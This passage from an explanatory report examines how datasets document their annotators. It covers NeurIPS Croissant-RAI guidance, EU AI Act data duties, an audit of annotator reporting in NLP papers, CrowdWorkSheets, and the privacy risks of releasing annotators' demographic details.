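8. The activities that produced it, including collection, cleaning and annotation.

The current NeurIPS guidelines do not include annotator demographics in their list of fields. An earlier version included it in a longer list of fields to complete "where relevant".

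Authors should use the last entry to describe annotation, including the labelling scheme, instructions, quality checks, any agreement scores, and the people, software and platforms involved. The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for completing the file, also tells authors to include annotators' locations and language backgrounds and, for crowdsourced work, the platform, the requirements for taking part and the pay. Under biases, they are told to report whether the annotators were a homogeneous group. NeurIPS has therefore restored some of the CrowdWorkSheets questions that Croissant-RAI left out, but as advice on what to write in a free-text box.

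The same guidance covers datasets for which a language model proposes labels and people check them, a practice not covered by any question in CrowdWorkSheets. Authors should explain how the people and the model worked together, because the quality and bias of the labels depend on both. McMillan-Major and Bender also want demographic information, as far as possible, about the training data of any software that produced the labels. A requester will rarely be able to supply this for a commercial language model.

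How much authors have to reveal depends on the reviewers. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, an automated report shows which entries are present, and reviewers judge whether the content is adequate. The organisers may reject a paper without review if an entry is empty or contains placeholder text. But the list of mandatory checks for new datasets includes only biases, limitations, intended use and sensitive information as examples of complete metadata, so authors who write little more than "crowdworkers labelled the data" might still pass review. The rules on pay are stricter for studies of how people interact with AI, where reviewers must look for confirmation that all participants were fairly compensated.

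The rule applies only to papers that introduce new datasets, including synthetic ones, according to a NeurIPS FAQ for authors. Authors who test a model on an existing public dataset don't have to find out who labelled it, so papers at the conference can still use older datasets whose annotators are unknown.

### Labelling and training data in EU law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats annotation mainly as a step in preparing data. Its strictest rules on data apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labelling. Providers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent, and examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. Under Annex IV, their technical documentation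 must describe the labelling procedures where relevant.

Neither provision expressly requires information about who the annotators were, how many people labelled each item or what they earned. Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative, but this concerns the people on whom the provider intends to use the system. Suppose a company trains a hiring system on 10,000 CVs that managers have rated for suitability. The CVs could match the population of applicants even if three managers in one office had supplied every rating. A careful provider should notice this problem when examining the data for bias or considering whether the ratings measure suitability, but the Act doesn't specifically require the provider to record who the managers were.

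These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The current text of the Act gives the date that applies to each kind of system. The technical documentation is for regulators, so people who use a dataset or are affected by the system may never see it.

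Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. Using the Commission's July 2025 template, they identify the model, describe their data sources, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as the original training, so preference data is in scope. But the template has no field for the annotators who supplied the preferences, their instructions or their pay, so a provider could comply without revealing whether 50 contractors or 5,000 members of the public had judged the answers.

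Providers of new models have had to publish this summary since August 2, 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027.

Jain and colleagues present compliance with the AI Act as one use of Croissant-RAI. Its protocol field could hold part of the description of labelling procedures that Annex IV requires. A provider who also filled in the demographics field would give more information than the Act expressly requires.

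### Prose or fixed fields?

Fixed fields make information easier to find. Software can list every dataset with an entry under annotatorDemographics, whereas someone with a thousand prose datasheets would have to search for many different phrases. Comparing the entries is harder, because nearly all the Croissant-RAI fields accept any text. One requester may write "gen X+", as in the DICES record, and another may write "45 and over". The DICES record even gives the number of labels per item in a sentence, although a user filtering datasets needs only the number, 104.

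Stricter fields would suit facts that are numbers or dates, such as the number of annotators, the labels per item, the hourly pay and the period of labelling. They would also make some evasions more obvious. Meta's statement for *Segment Anything* that the vendor set an hourly wage reads like an answer to the question about pay, but it would leave a field for dollars per hour blank. A number can still mislead, because an hourly wage based on the requester's estimate of the task time looks the same as one based on the actual time.

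Software can also lose or misread answers that a person would have understood. *RAI Metadata*, part of the documentation for Croissant Baker, a tool that creates Croissant files, describes two such faults in earlier versions. The tool's template misnamed the social impact field, so the tool silently dropped whatever users wrote there. If a user put "false" in quotation marks in the synthetic data field, the tool recorded that the dataset contained synthetic data. The current version stops and reports an error in both cases.

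The ACL checklist combines yes-or-no answers with written explanation. Anyone can count the "yes" answers, and each one refers to a section of the paper where the author can explain it. The count can still make the documentation look more thorough than it is, since a "yes" may refer to a full account of how the authors recruited and paid people or to a single sentence.

Prose works better than tick boxes for questions about reasons, such as why a requester favoured one group's perspective. Prose answers aren't always thoughtful, as the bare "No" on the form for *FACET* shows, but a user could piece together a better answer from the researchers' other responses. That would have been impossible if the form had only tick boxes.

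McMillan-Major and Bender suggest an inexpensive way to improve prose answers, in which someone from outside the project interviews a team member, turning each part of the data statement into a question. If the team member says the vendor set the wage, the interviewer can ask how much it was.

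## Is annotators' context recorded in practice, and does recording it help?

Researchers usually report how they recruited their annotators and how much those annotators labelled, but rarely report the annotators' age, gender or politics. It is less clear whether fuller records would help a dataset's users, because there has been very little research on this.

### An audit of 1,603 papers

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025, mostly at the main ACL conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks. They assessed each task separately because a paper may describe one task thoroughly and another hardly at all.

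Each task received a completeness score:

score = details the paper reports / details that apply to the task

Ten details, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Six more apply only to some tasks. The level of agreement, for example, applies only when there is more than one annotator. Another five apply to subjective and social topics such as hate speech: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

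Every detail has the same weight, so political orientation counts as much as the number of annotators. A paper that reports eight of 16 details scores 0.50. A paper on a subjective topic such as hate speech is scored on five more details, so if it reports the same eight and none of the extra five, it scores 8/21, or 0.38. Kunilovskaya's team found that papers on subjective topics were no better documented overall than others, but these papers had to report more to get the same score.

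Twelve people annotated 72 tasks in 41 papers and settled their disagreements by discussion, at an estimated cost of €6,300, or about €88 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the 1,603 papers for €8,300, about €3 per task. The model's answers matched 79.9% of those the annotators had agreed on (Krippendorff's alpha 0.61), while two people working independently matched each other 79.2% of the time (0.59).

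The model is therefore about as reliable as a single human reader, at least on straightforward papers. The researchers had excluded 20 of the 61 papers they chose for this check because the tasks were too hard to count or too complex. The model agreed with the human answers for 97% of tasks on whether the paper gave annotators' ages, but for only 72% on whether the paper released its guidelines.

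For 90.4% of tasks, papers reported how annotators were recruited, but they described annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They released guidelines for only 34.1%, so for about two thirds of tasks a reader can't check exactly what annotators were told to do. This matters because Röttger's experiment suggests that detailed guidelines can change labels a great deal.

The audit counts annotators' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, one of its higher figures, but this is misleading because it includes the roughly 40% of tasks that the model judged to need no special knowledge. Papers described the annotators' expertise for 78% of the remaining tasks.

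The audit recorded only 14 of the 2,667 tasks as keeping disagreement as a distribution of labels. Perspectivism therefore seems to have had little influence on ordinary practice, though some datasets with individual labels may be among the 76% of tasks for which the audit found no method of resolving disagreement.

### How often do papers describe annotators' backgrounds?

The audit's appendix gives the number of tasks for which papers reported each characteristic, which the next table converts to percentages.

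| Characteristic | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 39.9% | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figure for education greatly overstates how often papers report it. The model had instructions to count education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, and this rule accounts for about 80% of the cases. Without those cases, papers reported education for only about 8% of tasks. Much of the apparent improvement since 2021 comes from papers using experts more often.

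The audit has no category for race, so it doesn't measure how often papers report it. Some of the clearest group differences in the studies by Sap's team and by Pei and Jurgens were between racial groups. Some of the low reporting figures are also harmless, because only about a fifth of the papers dealt with subjective or social topics, and an annotator's age hardly matters for marking parts of speech.

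Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their search terms favour papers that emphasise annotation, so reporting may be worse elsewhere. Researchers may also have trained their annotators carefully without mentioning it, so a missing detail doesn't mean that they neglected the work.

Papers that introduce popular datasets seem to describe their annotators more often. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could fill in Croissant files from such papers. It found some information on annotator demographics in 43% of the 102 papers that people checked, and in 30% of another 500 that only a model read. These figures are probably higher than the audit's partly because one field covers every demographic characteristic, so a paper may need to mention only one to count. Even in this group, only 34% of papers named the annotation platform.

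Lupșa's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, examined about 60 datasets used in highly cited NeurIPS papers. Where the question applied, 48% of the datasets had no information on annotator training and 43% had none on agreement between annotators. Because these datasets have shaped much later work, the gaps affect more people than gaps in a typical paper would.

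### Did the ACL checklist improve reporting?

The ACL's conferences began using their Responsible NLP Checklist around 2022. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya's team fitted this equation to the completeness scores:

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × year × after

"After" is 0 for papers from before 2022 and 1 for later ones. If years are counted from 2022, b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, c is the immediate jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly improvement afterwards. The researchers found a modest immediate jump but no evidence of a substantial one. Scores kept rising after 2022, but more slowly than before.

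This doesn't show that the checklist failed. The method assumes that scores would have kept rising at the earlier rate without the checklist. But much of the earlier rise came from the ACL and NAACL conferences catching up with a third, EMNLP, and that would have slowed anyway. The analysis also had no comparison group of similar papers without a checklist, and only four years of data on either side of the checklist's introduction.

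At about the same time, the ACL conferences were also moving to a new reviewing system, and NeurIPS had introduced its own checklist in 2021, so some authors may have improved their reporting early. Papers also increasingly used annotators to evaluate models, which researchers document less thoroughly than they document new datasets. This shift can't fully explain the slowdown in progress, because progress slowed for both kinds of work.

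A more informative comparison may be between details the checklist asks for and details it doesn't.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | On the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% | Yes |
| Exact pay | 18.1% | 31.8% | Yes |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
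| How disagreements were resolved | 22.6% | 24.4% | No |
| Number of labels per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | No |

Reporting of instructions and pay improved considerably, while reporting of labels per item became less common, as one would expect if authors were responding to the checklist. But authors also became much more likely to report the number of annotators, which isn't on the checklist. The averages include improvements from before 2022, so some of the gains on instructions and pay may predate the checklist.

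### Who completes CrowdWorkSheets?

No survey seems to have counted how many requesters have completed CrowdWorkSheets. At least five projects have done so, including Meta's *Segment Anything*, *SAM 2*, *SAM 3* and *FACET*. Four forms from one company show that a large organisation can use the format, but not that it is common practice. None of the five projects is about offensive language, the subject of the invented example that Díaz and colleagues used to introduce the form.

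The fifth is a university experiment, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), in which volunteers divided videos into events and marked each as normal or abnormal. On the form, the researchers state that all the annotators were Spanish, university-educated and unpaid, and acknowledge that such a similar group may share an idea of what is abnormal. A reader could learn a lot from this, because the study was about disagreement and abnormality was largely a matter of opinion.

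The researchers answered other questions on the form less carefully. They answered "No" when asked whether any perspectives would be harmful to include, but under risks they explain that they excluded people from very different cultures so that annotators would share the researchers' sense of which videos were too disturbing. They also told annotators that no criterion was more valid than another, but removed outliers. Readers can spot these tensions by comparing the answers, but filling in the form did not prevent them.

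The researchers also left out the questions on release and maintenance because they did not plan to publish the labels. They used the form to describe an experiment rather than to guide dataset users.

### Does documentation change what users do?

Few experiments have tested this, and the clearest one tested a datasheet rather than information about annotators. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a sample of 171 photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked, then answered questions.

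Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about one, compared with four of the 12 without (33%). With so few people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 22% of the time.

According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. Even so, only five of the engineers with the datasheet mentioned biased training data while they worked, compared with four of those without it. One of the engineers with the datasheet never read it. Boyd ran the study in July 2020, during widespread protests against racism in policing, which may have made engineers in both groups more alert to such problems.

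The engineers' comments suggest that documentation can affect readers in different ways. One took the existence of a datasheet as a sign that someone had already discussed concerns about the data, but still read it critically. Another dismissed much of it as irrelevant, but became uncomfortable on reading that nobody had analysed how the data might affect the people in it. Admitting that an analysis wasn't done can therefore be useful, but a completed datasheet may reassure people who don't read it.

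The experiment provides little evidence about whether datasheets changed the engineers' decisions, because few of them proposed a solution before Boyd asked. Information about annotators may also be harder to act on than information about the images. An engineer who sees that a set of faces is mostly white, for example, can collect more photographs.

There is better evidence that detailed records help researchers. Maurer's team could correct the analysis of POPQUORN only because the dataset linked each rating to an anonymous annotator. A written summary of who the annotators were would not have been enough.

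### Privacy

Labels are most useful for research when they come with the annotator's background, but these details can also make annotators identifiable. Aroyo and colleagues released DICES-350 with an anonymous number, race, gender and age band for each annotator. Five racial groups, two genders and three age bands make 30 possible combinations, so the 104 annotators who passed the quality checks average about 3.5 per combination.

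Some combinations will have fewer annotators than the average of 3.5. If race, gender and age were unrelated among these annotators, about four of them would share their combination with no one else. Multiracial annotators would be the most likely to be alone in theirs, because there are only 13 of them across six combinations.

If only one annotator in an age band is a multiracial man, a colleague or recruiter who knew that he had taken part could find his row and read all 350 of his judgements. About 22% of the conversations were about race and 14% about politics, so his answers could reveal opinions he had never shared at work. His age band, race and gender alone don't reveal his name, since many people in the US share them.

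The annotators signed a form allowing Google to publish their answers without their names. The demographic survey was less clear. According to its text, Google would receive their responses only "in the aggregate", and the responses might appear in a publication or data release. Some annotators may therefore have expected Google to publish only totals.

Requesters can reduce the risk, but every method limits what researchers can do with the data. The next table shows some options for DICES-350.

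| What the requester releases | Average people per combination | What a researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Race, gender and three age bands | 3.5 | Nothing |
| Race, gender and two wider age bands | 5.2 | Differences within the wider bands |
| Race and gender | 10.4 | Any analysis of age |
| Totals for the whole group | – | Any comparison of groups' labels |
| Everything, but only to approved researchers | 3.5 | Time, and access for anyone refused |

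Coarser categories protect people only if the groups become large enough. They can also hide the effects researchers are looking for, such as the interaction between age and politics that Maurer's team found. Aroyo and colleagues had already simplified their data. Their survey offered ten options for race and five age bands, and covered sexual orientation and disability.

If a requester publishes only totals and its own analysis of group differences, nobody else can check that analysis the way Maurer's team checked Pei and Jurgens's.

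Restricted access keeps the detail while limiting who sees it, and the requester can make researchers promise not to identify anyone. But somebody has to review applications for as long as the data is in use. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to get approval, and the requester could refuse people who want to check its work.

Describing annotators in detail can put their privacy at risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues praise a dataset by Haber and colleagues (2023) for fully describing its 14 freelance annotators, including their ages, genders and self-reported ethnicities. Several of the ethnicities, such as Javanese and Minang, apply to only one person each. The totals alone reveal little, but if the same categories appeared beside the labels, anyone who knew the one Javanese annotator could look up that person's judgements.

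### Other objections to collecting demographics

Demographic categories from one country may not make sense in another. The larger part of DICES has 173 annotators, 93 of them in India, but only 53 are listed as Asian. At least 40 of the annotators in India must therefore be in another category. "Multiracial" seems most likely, since it contains 66 people, possibly because American racial categories meant little to them. A researcher who used these categories to compare Asian and multiracial annotators could be measuring something else.

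Requesters could ask about locally important categories, such as caste or region, or let people describe themselves, as Haber and colleagues did. This describes each country more accurately but makes countries harder to compare. For some tasks, questions about relevant experience or attitudes may work better than a standard list of groups, but they also need testing in each country.

Requesters may also recruit people from marginalised groups for their knowledge without giving them much in return. Someone who has experienced racist abuse may be asked to read hundreds of racist posts for a small fee. Díaz and colleagues describe content moderators who had to sign agreements not to discuss disturbing material, even to get support. They also cite research that compares outsourcing such work to poorer countries with exporting hazardous electronic waste.

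Leaving these groups out would not solve the problem, because other people would then decide what counts as abuse against them. But requesters should have a good reason for recruiting annotators by identity, especially since Goyal's team found mostly small differences between identity groups. They can also warn annotators about the content, pay them properly, make questions about background optional and let them stop at any time. Documentation can show whether requesters did these things, but it can't ensure that annotators benefit from the dataset.

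Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics report annotators' relevant characteristics, such as age, gender and political orientation. They add that nobody should press researchers to collect sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. Researchers rarely need to know annotators' politics for a dataset of grammatical labels, and in some countries recording annotators' sexual orientation could endanger them.

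Documentation also takes time. Arda and colleagues cite a survey of authors from the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track in which 16% reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting data and creating Croissant files. But requesters already know much of what users need, such as the instructions, the pay and the dates of the work. Copying these into a document takes little work compared with collecting the labels.

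Language models can do some of the remaining work. Arda's team had a model draft Croissant entries from dataset papers, and human reviewers fully approved the draft in 83.4% of their ratings. The models they tested were least reliable on long answers that draw on several parts of a paper. A model can't supply information that the authors never recorded. If nobody asked the annotators their ages, the requester would have to contact them again, which is often impossible once an anonymous crowd has finished.

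### Documentation for the people who do the work

Most documentation is written for people who use a dataset, but the data workers in Miceli and colleagues' study wanted it to be useful to them too. A form that users read after the work is finished comes too late to help the workers.

Workers have sometimes created their own records. Díaz and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a browser add-on that Mechanical Turk workers used to review requesters and read each other's reviews. It gave them information that the platform did not provide, such as which requesters treated workers badly. This suggests that workers will use documentation if it helps them decide which jobs to take.

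Requesters could provide some of this information themselves by showing workers a short version of the documentation before they accept a task. It could state the expected hourly pay, whether the task involves disturbing content, how often the requester rejects work, and how to appeal. The same facts would help dataset users, since unclear instructions and fear of rejection can affect the labels.

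Requesters may withhold information to keep a product secret, or because telling annotators what the researchers hope to find could influence their answers, but neither reason justifies hiding the pay or the risks. A more serious problem is that the requester controls what goes into the document. Díaz and colleagues report that requesters on some platforms could block workers who gave them feedback, and that Mechanical Turk reportedly suspended workers for criticising Amazon. Workers are unlikely to correct a document if doing so could cost them their income, so they would need a way to comment without giving their names to the requester.
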